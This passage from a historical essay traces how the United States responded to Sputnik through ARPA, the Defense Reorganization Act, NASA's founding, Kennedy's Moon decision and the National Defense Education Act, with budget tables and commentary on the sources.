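The committee's panels helped start several projects. A panel under the chemist George Kistiakowsky found in March 1958 that no company working on solid rocket propellants employed more than nine people with doctorates on the problem. Three months later ARPA had orders to find better propellants. Another panel's complaints about materials research led to an ARPA programme in 1959.

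Killian's committee was probably more useful to Eisenhower when he wanted to refuse something. Generals and manufacturers could say that a doubtful president did not understand the technology. The committee's members understood it, had access to the secret evidence and had no armed service to promote.

Their report on space, which Eisenhower published on 26 March 1958, is a mild example. It explained why space activities mattered but recommended a cautious pace, according to the introduction printed with the minutes of the National Security Council (1957). The panel on missile defence was blunter, telling Killian in April that there were "many reasons to question the ultimate utility of such systems". An attacker could send decoys along with the warheads, and the defender would have very little time to tell them apart. The panel wanted urgent research on the problem. Eisenhower funded the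 research and the development of Nike-Zeus but declined to put the system into production.

In March 1958 Eisenhower turned down a crash programme to fly a nuclear-powered aircraft, after his science advisers found little military value in an early flight. The programme's supporters had warned that a Soviet atomic aircraft would be another Sputnik. The Soviet Union never put one into service, and Kennedy cancelled the American project in 1961.

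The scientists were less impartial about spending on science. ARPA gave research equipment to nearly all of the sixty universities it considered, and some of its own staff called the grants a "pork barrel". The committee also depended on a president who wanted its advice. Richard Nixon abolished it in 1973, after some of its members publicly opposed projects he favoured.

### The Defense Reorganization Act

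Eisenhower had wanted a more unified military since the Second World War, and Congress had already strengthened the defence secretary in 1949 and 1953. On 3 April 1958 he asked Congress to go much further, in a bill he had drafted largely himself. He argued that separate land, sea and air warfare was gone forever. He could have made that argument without Sputnik, but rivalry between the services now looked like a reason the United States had come second to the Soviet Union.

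Eisenhower signed the Defense Reorganization Act in August 1958. It removed the Army, Navy and Air Force departments from the chain of command over forces in the field, which now ran from the president and the defence secretary to joint commanders. It also created a director of defence research and engineering to supervise all military research. The post went to Herbert York, a physicist who had been ARPA's chief scientist and now outranked ARPA's director, his former boss. York could also stop the services from duplicating each other's work. Preventing such duplication had been one of the main reasons for creating ARPA.

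### How ARPA lost space

ARPA's director was Roy Johnson, a vice-president of General Electric who had taken a pay cut from $158,000 to $18,000. He thought his job was to launch satellites. But Eisenhower approved ARPA's first space projects in March 1958 on the condition that officials would review them if Congress created a civilian space agency. NASA opened that October and took over the scientific satellites.

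Johnson had told Congress that the wording of the NASA bill might let civilians limit the military's use of space, and that this "could be disastrous". Congress changed the bill to protect military projects, but Johnson had contradicted the president in public, and the White House scientists did not trust him afterwards.

Van Atta's *Fifty Years of Innovation and Discovery* oversimplifies when it says that ARPA's space role was "spun off within the first year to become NASA". NASA grew out of an older aeronautics agency, and ARPA kept the military satellites for another year. In September 1959 McElroy assigned reconnaissance and missile-warning satellites to the Air Force, navigation satellites to the Navy and communications satellites to the Army. NASA received the large Saturn rocket and TIROS, which DARPA's *The Sputnik surprise* describes as the prototype for today's weather satellites.

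ARPA had partly done what McElroy wanted. Putting space under one agency reduced duplication, but it did less to limit ambition. The services sent ARPA requests for Moon bases and manned space patrols, and it refused to start any lunar project before the late 1960s. It also warned them that they would have to pay to operate whatever it developed. But Johnson's staff had large ambitions of their own. Their first full estimate of what the agency needed was $2.5 billion, and the first budget included work on a rocket driven by exploding nuclear bombs.

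### Surviving without space

Few people had expected ARPA to be permanent. Lyndon Johnson had called it "a temporary expediency", and some of its own officers thought it should close once it had lost the satellite programmes. Roy Johnson left in November 1959. By fiscal 1961 the agency's budget had fallen to about $200 million.

Shortly before leaving, Johnson sent McElroy a paper that considered abolishing the agency but recommended turning it towards basic research. The agency already had the beginnings of such a programme in work that Johnson had mostly left to his staff.

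| Work | When ARPA received it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and rockets | February 1958 | Went to NASA and the services, mostly by 1960 |
| Missile defence | February 1958 | Largest programme of the 1960s; most went to the Army in 1968 |
| Solid propellants | June 1958 | More than 50 research contracts in the first year |
| Materials | June 1959 | University laboratories, later passed to the National Science Foundation |
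| Detecting nuclear tests | 1959 | Supported the talks that led to the test ban treaty of 1963 |
| Counterinsurgency | 1961 | Closed in the early 1970s |
| Computing | 1961–62 | Led to the ARPANET in 1969 |

York had taken the satellites away from the agency, but he still found it useful. He gave it the materials programme because he thought the services would drop the work whenever their budgets fell. He said "they take out the things that weren't invented by them".

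ARPA was also easy to keep. It had only about seventy professional staff and no laboratories or factories. Since its directive named no field, a defence secretary could give it new work without asking Congress to change its purpose. The services had pressed for a small agency without laboratories because they wanted it to be weak. Those limits probably helped it survive, because a larger organisation built around rockets would have been much harder to redirect.

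An agency with a broad remit may take on bad projects. Under Kennedy, ARPA began Project AGILE, which Defense Media Network describes as a decade-long, highly classified programme in support of American efforts in Vietnam. Four years after it was founded in response to Sputnik, ARPA was testing rifles for South Vietnamese soldiers. Congress grew hostile to the project as the war went badly, and the agency gave it up. ARPA became the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) in 1972. By the mid-1970s its directors had reorganised it around fields of technology instead of particular missions, according to the anniversary volume *DARPA*.

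### The path to the ARPANET

The ARPANET, the computer network from which the internet grew, came twelve years after Sputnik, and most of the important decisions behind it had little to do with space. People often credit Sputnik with the internet because ARPA paid for the network.

In 1961 the Kennedy administration was worried about how commanders would control nuclear forces in a crisis, and asked ARPA to study the problem. ARPA took over a large spare Air Force computer for the work. In October 1962 ARPA's director, Jack Ruina, hired the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider to run the programme. Licklider was more interested in how people and computers could work together, and he put much of the money into time-sharing, which lets many people use one machine at once. In 1963 he wrote to the researchers he was funding about linking their computers.

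In 1966 Robert Taylor, who ran ARPA's computing office, had three terminals in his room, each connected to a different distant computer with its own commands. He proposed a network so that researchers could share computers, which were too expensive to buy for everyone. Charles Herzfeld, the agency's director, moved a million dollars from missile defence to pay for it.

Lawrence Roberts, an engineer whom Taylor recruited from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, planned the network. It used packet switching, which means cutting a message into small blocks, sending each separately and putting them back together at the other end. Paul Baran of the RAND Corporation and Donald Davies of Britain's National Physical Laboratory had independently worked out this method. The engineering company Bolt Beranek and Newman built the machines that passed the blocks along. On 29 October 1969 a computer in Los Angeles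 sent the first message to one at the Stanford Research Institute, and by the end of the year the network had four sites.

Sputnik led to the creation of ARPA, and therefore to a source of money that a director could redirect quickly. Even the million dollars came from a missile-defence programme that had grown out of the alarm of 1957. Baran was also responding partly to the fear of Soviet missiles, since he was looking for a way to keep military communications working after a nuclear attack. The ARPANET itself, however, was built to share computers.

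Sputnik deserves much less credit for computer networking in general. The American military was already paying for advanced computers before 1957, and had linked some of them by telephone line for air defence. Davies came up with packet switching in a British civilian laboratory while thinking about how to make computers easier to use from a distance. Someone would probably have built a similar network without ARPA, though perhaps several years later. The people who created the agency in 1958 were not trying to build a computer network. That April, York had to explain what a computer was to members of a House subcommittee when he asked them for money for missile defence.

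## NASA and the decision to go to the Moon

A Soviet missile had alarmed the country, and in February 1958 the Pentagon ran almost the whole American space programme. By October a civilian agency, NASA, had taken over the scientific satellites and the plans to put people into space. Eisenhower could hand these to civilians because his advisers saw little military use in them. Missiles and spy satellites stayed with the Defense Department. NASA did not start racing to the Moon until 1961, after another Soviet success and under a different president.

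### Choosing a home for space

Killian at first leaned towards putting the Pentagon in charge of space research. On 30 December, Killian (1957) wrote in *Memorandum on Organizational Alternatives for Space Research and Development* that the Defense Department could sponsor all space research, since that research depended on its rockets and test sites. But he reported that many scientists strongly opposed this because they feared that officers would limit the research to military needs, and that the rest of the world would regard American space science as weapons work.

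Eisenhower leaned the same way. On 4 February 1958 he told Republican leaders that defence had priority for now and that he did not want to duplicate work. He thought the Pentagon could carry out non-military projects on the orders of a civilian scientific group. Vice President Richard Nixon wanted a separate agency. He said it would look better abroad, and that officers would neglect projects with no foreseeable military value. Kraemer reprints the minutes in *Organizing for Exploration*. ARPA took control of space projects three days after the meeting. *NACA's Metamorphosis Begins*, part of a NASA history, describes this as only an interim measure, but the minutes suggest that Eisenhower had not yet decided it would be temporary.

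Some members of Congress wanted to put the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that ran nuclear weapons and reactor work, in charge of space, and others wanted a new cabinet department. The remaining candidate was the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which had run the government's aircraft research since 1915. Killian's office compared the options in February, and on 5 March Killian, Nelson Rockefeller and the budget director, Percival Brundage, compared them again for Eisenhower.

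| Option | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department, through ARPA | Had the rockets and most of the experienced engineers | Secrecy would hamper work with other countries, and military aims might crowd out science |
| Atomic Energy Commission | Civilian, well run and popular in Congress | Knew little about rockets or flight |
| Entirely new agency | Could have whatever powers it needed | Slow to legislate for, staff and build |
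| Department of Science and Technology | Direct access to the president | Too controversial to pass soon |
| Enlarged NACA | Civilian, with 7,500 staff and $300 million of laboratories | Had little experience of managing large contracts |

Five months after Sputnik, Killian, Rockefeller and Brundage recommended that an enlarged NACA lead the space programme. They judged that the programme had "relatively limited military significance, at least for the foreseeable future", so the armed services had no strong claim to it. The missiles stayed with the armed services.

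The President's Science Advisory Committee's *Introduction to Outer Space* (1958) explains why weapons in orbit looked unpromising. A bomb released from a satellite does not fall, because it is moving at the satellite's speed and stays in orbit beside it. Sending it straight down would take a rocket launch as large as an intercontinental missile's. A gentle push would bring it down slowly, but the push would have to come from halfway around the world. A missile on the ground was easier to use. The committee saw military value in satellites for communications and reconnaissance, and Eisenhower left these with the Pentagon.

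Speed also counted heavily. An entirely new agency might have been the best permanent answer, but it would have needed a debate in Congress and a newly recruited staff. NACA already had laboratories and needed only an amended law. Its members had also proposed a national space programme in January, in which NACA would do much of the research and launching, and according to the March memorandum it would struggle to keep its best people if it were left out. The alarm therefore favoured an organisation that could start at once, even though everyone involved knew the work might change it beyond recognition.

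Eisenhower accepted the plan the same day. According to a record by his staff secretary, Goodpaster (1958), the group rejected any scheme that combined civilian and military programmes.

### What Congress changed

In his *Special Message to the Congress Relative to Space Science and Exploration* of 2 April, Eisenhower (1958) asked for a National Aeronautics and Space Agency built around NACA. He said exploring space required scientists at home and abroad to cooperate, and a civilian agency would show that the country wanted to use space peacefully. He listed prestige among the reasons for a space programme but did not mention a race.

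The Pentagon tried to keep more than Eisenhower had intended. By May its representatives had persuaded NACA to leave them all the projects for putting a man in space, along with a planned engine with a million pounds of thrust. Maurice Stans, who had succeeded Brundage as budget director, told Eisenhower that this directly contradicted his instructions and that NACA had felt obliged to accept the best terms it could get. Eisenhower had both sides told to reconsider. That summer ARPA's director, Roy Johnson, refused to approve an Air Force project called Man-in-Space-Soonest. According to *Birth of NASA*, he said the president saw no valid role for the military in human space flight.

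The main dispute in Congress was over who would direct space policy. The House wanted a weak advisory committee of seventeen members, which suited Eisenhower. The Senate, led on this subject by Lyndon Johnson, wanted a strong policy board of seven. Eisenhower objected that it would take over the president's authority. When he met Johnson on 7 July, Johnson suggested that the president chair the board, and Eisenhower agreed. Congress named it the National Aeronautics and Space Council.

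The Soviet Union launched the 1,330-kilogram Sputnik 3 on 15 May, while the bill was in committee. Robert Hotz of Aviation Week hoped it would push "Congressional nitpickers" into action. The House passed its bill on 2 June and the Senate followed two weeks later. But hearings had been under way since April, so the satellite probably sped up a bill that would have passed anyway.

Eisenhower signed the National Aeronautics and Space Act on 29 July. The act gave NASA the job of expanding knowledge and keeping the United States "a leader" in space science and technology, but set no destination or date. When NASA opened on 1 October, about 8,000 of its 8,240 employees came from NACA, according to NASA.

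### The advice to go slowly

Killian's scientists had already drawn up a timetable for space, but left out the years because nobody knew how much the country would spend. They put simple contact with the Moon under "Early", human flight in orbit under "Later", and human exploration of the Moon under "Still Later".

The scientists also explained why sending people to the Moon could wait. Instruments could do much of the science at far lower cost, because a transmitter of one or two watts could send measurements back from the Moon, whereas carrying people there and back would need enormous rockets. The scientists thought a human landing might come within one or two decades or might not come that century, and quoted a rough estimate of "a couple of billion dollars" for it. The White House had earlier promised a Vanguard launch for December, and the scientists sensibly advised the government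 to be modest in its predictions and "quietly bold" in carrying them out.

James Doolittle, who chaired NACA, took the same position in Congress that May. He called an early shot at the Moon a "stunt" and said that Soviet firsts should not divert the country from its own objectives.

Eisenhower agreed with most of this. At the meeting on 4 February, Senator William Knowland pressed him to send a probe to the Moon for its psychological effect. Eisenhower said he would rather have a good Redstone missile than hit the Moon, because "we didn't have any enemies on the moon". He conceded that a probe might be all right if an existing rocket could carry it. ARPA tried to send one on 17 August, but the rocket exploded after 77 seconds.

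Eisenhower was firmer in limiting human spaceflight. In 1958 NASA began Project Mercury, which aimed to put one astronaut at a time into orbit. In December 1960 a panel of his science advisers estimated that landing people on the Moon would cost $26 billion to $38 billion. Eisenhower would not pay for it, and his last budget gave NASA no money to build a crewed spacecraft to follow Mercury. The decision was easy under his own 1957 test, which required a project to justify its cost through science or defence.

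### Why the race came in 1961

Kennedy's election did not by itself start a race to the Moon. In March 1961 he gave NASA more money for large rockets but put off deciding on a successor to the Mercury spacecraft. According to American Spacecraft's *The Kennedy Perspective on Space*, he had little direct interest in space and treated Soviet achievements there as a Cold War problem.

On 12 April Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth. Five days later Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated them within three days. While the invasion was failing, Kennedy called in Lyndon Johnson, now his vice president, according to American Spacecraft's *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities*. The next day Kennedy sent Johnson a list of questions.

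Kennedy (1961), in *Memorandum for Vice President*, asked whether the United States could beat the Soviets with a laboratory in space, a trip around the Moon or a landing there, and whether any other programme offered "dramatic results in which we could win". He also asked whether people were working 24 hours a day on existing projects, and if not, why not. He did not ask what the United States would learn from these projects or whether they would make the country safer.

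Kennedy did not mention Cuba either. His staff had spent a week discussing how to respond to Gagarin's flight, so it is the better documented cause. The failed invasion probably made him less willing to accept another public defeat, but the evidence for this is mostly the timing.

Johnson replied on 28 April with *Evaluation of Space Program* (Johnson, 1961), a memorandum that Edward Welsh of the Space Council had drafted. Johnson warned that other countries would tend to side with the power they expected to win in the long run, and increasingly judged this by achievements in space. He argued that if the United States did not make a strong effort now, the Soviet lead in influence over "men's minds" would become too great to overcome. But no ally had left NATO because of a Soviet satellite, and Johnson offered no evidence that one would.

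His argument for choosing the Moon was better. The Soviets could already launch a laboratory with several people aboard, so the United States would probably lose a race to do so. Neither country could yet fly people around the Moon or land them there. The Soviets had a head start, but the United States had greater resources and, with a strong effort, might do both first by 1966 or 1967. A more distant goal gave the Americans time to catch up. The next day, von Braun (1961) wrote in *Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States* that there was "an excellent chance" of winning a race to land on the Moon.

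Johnson had also listed areas in which the United States was already ahead. It had programmes for weather, communications, navigation and mapping satellites, and he believed the Soviets had none. These satellites would have been useful to other countries and could be ready fairly soon, but they were much less dramatic than a Moon landing.

Most of the people Johnson consulted stood to gain from a larger programme, including NASA's leaders, von Braun, General Schriever of the Air Force, and the construction magnate George Brown, whose company later won work on NASA's new centre in Houston. Kennedy's science adviser and the budget office, who might object, also took part, but Kennedy had asked how to win, and the group had eight days to answer.

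On 25 May 1961, Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him before the end of the decade. He wanted another $7 billion to $9 billion for space over five years, according to the JFK Library (2020). By then the government knew that there was no missile gap, so the remaining reason to race was prestige. Kennedy had now accepted the argument Arthur Larson made to Eisenhower in October 1957, that the United States should win the next firsts.

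Kennedy was not responding to public demand for a Moon landing. In February 1961, NASA had hired consultants to find out what educated professionals thought of its work. *The Space Age at the Grass Roots* (McQuaid, 2006) reports that few of the lawyers they questioned knew that NASA existed or what it did. Scientists knew more about it but mostly doubted the scientific value of sending people into space. The consultants also warned that opposition would grow with NASA's budget.

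### The money

The table gives budget authority, the amount Congress allowed each agency to commit, as reported in the *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President*. Fiscal years then began in July, so fiscal 1961 ended five weeks after Kennedy's speech.

| Fiscal year | NASA ($ million) | Defense Department space programmes ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 331 | 490 |
| 1960 | 524 | 561 |
| 1961 | 964 | 814 |
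| 1962 | 1,825 | 1,298 |
| 1963 | 3,673 | 1,550 |
| 1964 | 5,100 | 1,599 |
| 1965 | 5,250 | 1,574 |
| 1966 | 5,175 | 1,689 |

NASA's budget nearly tripled in its first two years, almost entirely under Eisenhower, and then grew more than fivefold by 1965. Eisenhower's restraint therefore still allowed rapid growth, though from a small base. The Pentagon had more money for space than NASA did until fiscal 1961, so creating a civilian agency did not immediately make the American space effort mainly civilian.

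NASA's spending peaked a year after its budget authority because contractors bill the government after it has committed the money. NASA spent $5.9 billion in fiscal 1966, according to OpenTheBooks' *National Aeronautics and Space Administration*. That was 4.41 percent of all federal spending, its highest share ever, according to *Budget of NASA* on Kris Yotam's wiki. In 2024 its share was below 0.4 percent, based on figures from The Planetary Society.

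Apollo cost a total of $25.8 billion, according to The Planetary Society's *Project Apollo Program Obligations* (2022). This was more than ten times the rough figure in the scientists' 1958 pamphlet. But it was almost exactly the low end of the range that Eisenhower's panel gave him in 1960, so Kennedy's government could have known roughly what the program would cost.

Political support for Apollo faded before anyone reached the Moon. In 1965, Johnson's economic advisers persuaded him to hold down the space budget as the costs of the Vietnam War and his social programmes rose. NASA later cancelled the last three planned landings. Kraemer thinks the country never formed a lasting agreement about its goals in space because Apollo grew so fast and the motives behind it were short-lived.

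### How much Apollo owes to Sputnik

Without Sputnik, Kennedy would have had far less to work with in April 1961. He had a civilian agency with its own rocket engineers, astronauts in training and large engines under development. He also had the Space Council, which Johnson had wanted and Eisenhower had resisted, and used it to organise the review.

But Eisenhower had nearly all of this in 1960 and still refused to send Americans to the Moon. Three and a half years passed between Sputnik and Gagarin's flight, and for most of that time American policy followed the slow timetable of 1958. Sputnik made a Moon race possible and got Americans used to counting firsts, but starting the race also took Gagarin's flight and a president who thought it was dangerous to lose that count.

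Shanahan (2014), in *Eisenhower's Parallel Track*, argues that even Eisenhower's space policy was not a reaction to Sputnik, which "had no impact on the policies already in place". He traces the policy from the American hydrogen bomb tests of 1954, through missiles and spy planes, to the Space Act. He also thinks historians have given Lyndon Johnson too much credit for the act and the White House too little.

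Good evidence supports part of this. The act kept science separate from missiles, as Eisenhower had chosen to do with Vanguard in 1955. His officials also wrote the bill, and Congress's main addition was the Space Council.

But Shanahan's claim is too strong, because Eisenhower's principles predated Sputnik but the agency and its timing did not. In February 1958 he told Republican leaders that the Pentagon should probably do the work. That is hard to reconcile with a settled plan for a civilian agency, especially since NASA says he had spoken publicly of one in Oklahoma City the previous November. Sputnik also led him to give the satellites top priority and to ask for a new agency within six months.

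If Shanahan is right about the principles, Kennedy's decision looks like even more of a break with Eisenhower's policy. That policy led to spy satellites, scientific instruments and a balanced budget, but it did not require a crewed Moon landing by 1970.

### What haste cost

NASA grew faster than it could train people to supervise the work. It handled about 44,000 purchasing actions in 1960 and almost 300,000 in 1965, while its staff roughly tripled. Companies did most of the building, and by 1965 there were eleven contract workers for every NASA employee. Kraemer describes engineers who joined to do engineering and became overworked contract monitors.

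On 27 January 1967 three astronauts, Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee, died in their Apollo spacecraft during a rehearsal on the launch pad. Technicians had filled the sealed cabin with pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, in which many ordinary materials burn fiercely. A fire started, probably from an electrical fault. The inner hatch opened inwards, and the rising pressure held it shut.

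In its report that April, NASA's review board could not identify the exact source of the spark, but it found vulnerable wiring, too much flammable material in the cabin, and poor design, workmanship and quality control. The rocket had no fuel in it, so nobody had classed the rehearsal as hazardous, and rescue crews were not ready.

Some of the circumstances of the Apollo 1 fire are consistent with a rushed programme. In December 1965 General Samuel Phillips, who directed Apollo, had complained to North American Aviation, the spacecraft's builder, about late and poor work. In his 1961 memorandum, Johnson had asked for "every practical precaution" for the safety of the crews alongside greater speed, but this general instruction did not lead anyone to test how the cabin would burn. The Soviet programme had a similar disaster three months after the fire, when Vladimir Komarov died on the first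 crewed flight of the Soyuz spacecraft. The flight had gone ahead even though all the uncrewed tests had run into serious trouble.

Still, the fire is weak evidence about racing in particular. NASA had used pure oxygen in its earlier spacecraft because it was lighter and simpler than a mixture of gases. None of those spacecraft had caught fire, which made the danger easy to overlook. The board investigated the causes of one accident and could not compare Apollo with a slower programme. NASA had also appointed the board, so the board had little reason to question the deadline.

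Later accidents show that similar failures can happen without a race. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA was under pressure to keep a schedule because it was trying to fly often enough to make the shuttle economical. Investigators blamed a faulty seal, a badly informed decision to launch and a "silent" safety programme.

After the Apollo fire, NASA replaced the hatch with one that opened outwards in seconds, removed much of the flammable material and stopped using pure oxygen in the cabin on the launch pad. It flew no astronauts for more than twenty months. Two Americans still landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969, five months before Kennedy's deadline, so NASA had time for at least some of the safety work it had left undone before the fire.

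## The National Defense Education Act

Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act on 2 September 1958, five weeks after the law that created NASA. Its supporters had sought federal money for education for decades. Sputnik let them present this funding as a defence measure, but they gave up several of the things they had most wanted.

### Why earlier bills failed

Congress had traditionally left schools to the states and paid for education only in special cases, such as land-grant colleges in 1862 and college fees for veterans after the Second World War. Supporters of broader aid wanted money for school buildings and teachers' salaries. The Senate passed several of their bills in the late 1940s and the 1950s, but none got through the House. Stewart McClure, the chief clerk of the Senate committee that handled education, told the Senate Historical Office in 1983 that the opponents'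 three Rs were "Reds, race, and religion".

Race was probably the hardest of the three. The Supreme Court had ruled against segregated public schools in 1954, but the Southern states still ran them. Adam Clayton Powell, a black congressman from New York, proposed amendments to deny those schools federal money. He argued that without such a rule Congress would "build a dual system of Jim Crow Education" (Rose, 2016, *The Public Policy Roots of Women's Increasing College Degree Attainment*). Southern members would not vote for a bill with Powell's amendment, and supporters of civil rights found it hard to vote for one without it. Members who opposed all federal aid could therefore help defeat a bill by voting for the amendment. McClure suspected that such people encouraged Powell to offer it.

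Religion divided Congress in a similar way. Catholics wanted a share of any money for their own schools, and many others objected to spending taxes on church schools. "Reds" referred to the fear of subversive teaching. The Chamber of Commerce, a business group, also warned that Washington would take control of local schools, though McClure thought its members mainly disliked the taxes.

Even a bill that survived all this had to get past Howard Smith of Virginia, whose Rules Committee decided which bills reached the House floor. Bills to help college students did no better than bills to help schools. In 1956 members proposed some 50 bills for student loans or scholarships, and every one failed, according to *The Cold War, Technology and the American University* (Douglass, 1999).

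### What was ready in October 1957

Carl Elliott, an Alabama congressman who chaired the House subcommittee on education, had begun hearings on scholarships and loans in August 1957. In *Why Sputnik's signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms*, his aide Mary Jolley told WHYY that, as far as she could recall, they were at a hearing in South Dakota when they heard about the satellite. Elliott told her they should hurry home because "this is our chance to do something".

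The chairman of McClure's committee, Senator Lister Hill, also came from Alabama. He was in Europe when Sputnik launched, so McClure wrote a memorandum about the opportunity and had Hill's secretary put it on top of the senator's messages. Hill called the staff in within ten minutes of reaching his office.

*Knowledgeable Human Capital and Education in the Eisenhower Administration* argues that the administration was already addressing the shortage of trained scientists and unequal access to education before the launch. McClure gave less credit to Marion Folsom's Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. He said its officials found out whom the Senate staff were consulting, consulted the same people, and so produced a very similar bill.

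McClure was proud of having had the idea first, and his account probably understates the role of Folsom's department. The House Committee on Education and Labor noted in its July 1958 report, *National Defense Education Act of 1958*, that its bill included all of the department's corresponding proposals. The committee had added only two programmes, student loans and research on teaching by television and film. The loans, which became the best-known part of the act, therefore came from Congress.

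Much of the National Defense Education Act was new, although the campaign for federal aid and the idea of helping students pay for college were old. By Stewart McClure's own account, he and his colleagues spent several weeks asking chemists, engineers, language teachers and others what they needed, and staff from both houses then drafted the essentials in Montgomery, Alabama. The Senate Historical Office's *Stewart E. McClure* instead says he suggested repackaging a bill that Congress was already considering, and people often describe the act as an old bill with a new name. The act left out the main aims of the federal aid campaign, offering no money to build schools or pay ordinary teachers' salaries.

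The link between education and defence was older than any of these bills. *The First Line of Defense* (Ponte, 2016) traces it through both world wars, when the government used colleges to train servicemen, and treats the 1958 act as the end of that process. Ponte argues convincingly that educators and officials were familiar with the argument. But they had been familiar with it throughout the early Cold War, and student aid had still failed in 1956.

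### What the word "defense" did

McClure said he invented the "God-awful title". He thought education was for developing the human spirit and had nothing to do with battleships, but he could not see how anyone would attack a bill with that name.

The defence label was most useful against the fear of federal control, because defence was plainly a federal responsibility. The act's opening section refers to a "present emergency" and states that the country's security requires the fullest development of young people's abilities. The next section forbids any federal official to control what schools teach or whom they employ. Hill's committee also chose its witnesses well. McClure said that when an opponent complained of socialism, supporters could point to Edward Teller and the hydrogen bomb.

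The bill avoided fights over race and religion more through careful drafting than through its "defense" label. Hill and Elliott had both signed the Southern Manifesto, a 1956 protest against the Supreme Court's ruling on segregation, and their bill did not require any school to desegregate. Private schools, many of them Catholic, could borrow money for equipment, while public schools received grants.

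Elliott's side also gave up the scholarships in the House committee's bill, which would have awarded about 23,000 new ones a year, worth $500 to $1,000 each. Members denounced them as wasteful and socialist, and the House removed them. McClure believed that Elliott had steered the argument towards scholarships so that opponents could win on that point and let the rest pass. Loans were easier to defend, as 77 percent of Americans favoured federal loans for college students in a Gallup poll in January 1958. The bill got past the Rules Committee by 266 votes to 108.

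Nobody can know how many votes the word "defense" changed, because Congress never voted on the same bill under another name. The failure of the 1956 bills suggests that alarm over Sputnik made a large difference. But those bills did not have the support of both committees and the administration, and Sputnik may have mattered mainly because it brought the committees and the administration together.

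### What the act paid for

The sums below come from the U.S. Congress's *National Defense Education Act of 1958* and cover the four fiscal years from July 1958 to June 1962.

| Title | Purpose | Authorised ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| II | Student loans, including up to $25 million to help colleges pay their share | 320 |
| III | Equipment and supervision for school science, mathematics and languages | 300 |
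| IV | 5,500 graduate fellowships | No sum named |
| V | Testing, guidance and training for school counsellors | 88 |
| VI | Language centres, research and training for language teachers | 61 |
| VII | Research on television, radio and film in teaching | 18 |
| VIII | Training for technicians below college level | 60 |
| IX | Science information service | No sum named |
| | Total of the named sums | 847 |

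These figures are ceilings, and Congress still had to vote the money each year. They also help explain why quoted totals differ so much. The first year's share was about $177 million. *A Study of the Controversy Over Section 1001 (f)* (Tibbals, 1960) gives $840 million, which matches the House committee's estimate for its earlier bill, when scholarships were still included. The committee expected winding down the programmes to cost another $230 million, so totals that include this exceed $1 billion.

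The act offered students generous loans of up to $1,000 a year and $5,000 in all. Borrowers paid no interest while studying, and then had ten years to repay at 3 percent. Those who became public school teachers could have a tenth of the debt cancelled for each year they taught, up to half the total. Colleges had to give special consideration to good students who wanted to teach or who were strong in science, mathematics, engineering or languages. But students of any subject could borrow, which does not easily fit a narrow idea of defence.

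Title III paid half the cost of school equipment if states or local districts paid the other half. This made equipment such as microscopes cheaper for districts relative to books. In a 1961 Senate debate in the Congressional Record, one speaker described a school with a stock of scientific equipment and a beautiful library that had no reference books. One school is weak evidence, but any district with a fixed budget would have had the same incentive to buy equipment instead of books.

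The graduate fellowships went to students in new or expanded programmes, with preference for those who wanted to teach in colleges. Each fellowship paid the student $2,000 to $2,400 a year, plus an allowance for dependants, and paid the university up to $2,500 a year. The 5,500 fellowships would have cost at most about $78 million if every fellow had stayed for the full three years, not counting the allowances for dependants. Title VI paid up to half the cost of centres that taught languages the government or business needed but few colleges offered. Under Title V, states tested secondary pupils to find the most able and encouraged them to go to college.

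### The loyalty oath

Anyone who received money under the act had to swear allegiance to the United States. They also had to sign an affidavit that they did not believe in, belong to or support any organisation that taught the violent or illegal overthrow of the government.

McClure blamed the requirement on Roy James, a Republican aide who wanted to impress Senator Barry Goldwater and keep his job. According to McClure, James suggested it to the committee's senior Republican as the members were finishing the bill. Hill accepted it, telling McClure they could get rid of it later. The idea was not new, since the National Science Foundation had required similar affidavits since 1950, according to *Loyalty Affidavit* (Physics Today, 1962). Hill would also have found it hard to refuse a loyalty test in a bill he was promoting as a defence measure.

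Bryn Mawr, Haverford, Princeton and Swarthmore refused to join the loan programme from the start, and Time listed nine more colleges that later withdrew. The colleges objected that the government gave much larger subsidies to farmers and businessmen without asking them to declare that they were not disloyal. They also doubted that any communist would hesitate to sign such a declaration. In November 1959 Harvard turned down $357,873 and Yale withdrew at the same time, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Corporation Vote Rejects NDEA Student Loan Funds* (1959).

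Most colleges stayed in the loan program. Vassar's faculty deplored the affidavit, but the college kept offering the loans, as its president explained in a letter reproduced in Vassar College's *January 13, 1960*. In 1961 an editorial in The Harvard Crimson called Harvard one of the few institutions "still wealthy enough to defy Congress" on such an issue. The House committee had estimated that about 30 percent of the country's full-time students attended colleges that reported no loan funds of their own. If one of those colleges had refused the federal loans, its students could not have borrowed elsewhere on campus.

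Senator John F. Kennedy tried to repeal the requirement in 1959, but the Senate sent his bill back to committee by 49 votes to 42. McClure thought Kennedy had rushed the bill to get a headline and had not counted the votes. That December Eisenhower said he favoured dropping the affidavit and keeping the oath, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Opposition Rises Against Affidavit In NDEA Loans* (1959).

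Congress repealed the affidavit clause, which Hill had expected to remove later, in October 1962, when Kennedy was president. The clause had lasted four years. The new law instead set criminal penalties for members of subversive organisations who took the loans, The Harvard Crimson reported in *House Repeals NDEA Affidavit* (1962). *Yale Decides to Rejoin NDEA Loan Program* (Paisner, 1962) reports that Yale immediately asked for almost $900,000.

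### The National Science Foundation and new courses

The quickest money for science education went through the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that already paid for research, fellowships and summer courses for teachers. In January 1958 Eisenhower asked Congress for a fivefold increase in the Foundation's education budget. Congress provided about $9 million extra almost immediately. For fiscal 1959 it raised the education budget by more than 300 percent, to about $60 million, according to the National Science Foundation's *The Year of the Earth Satellites*. The Foundation could spend the money quickly because it mostly needed to expand existing programs.

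The reform of school science had also begun before Sputnik. In 1956 Jerrold Zacharias, a physicist at MIT, started a committee to write a new high school physics course. The National Science Foundation was funding this course and work on mathematics, and it planned similar studies in chemistry and biology. These courses concentrated on basic principles. After October 1957 the reformers had more money and public attention, but they had already chosen their direction.

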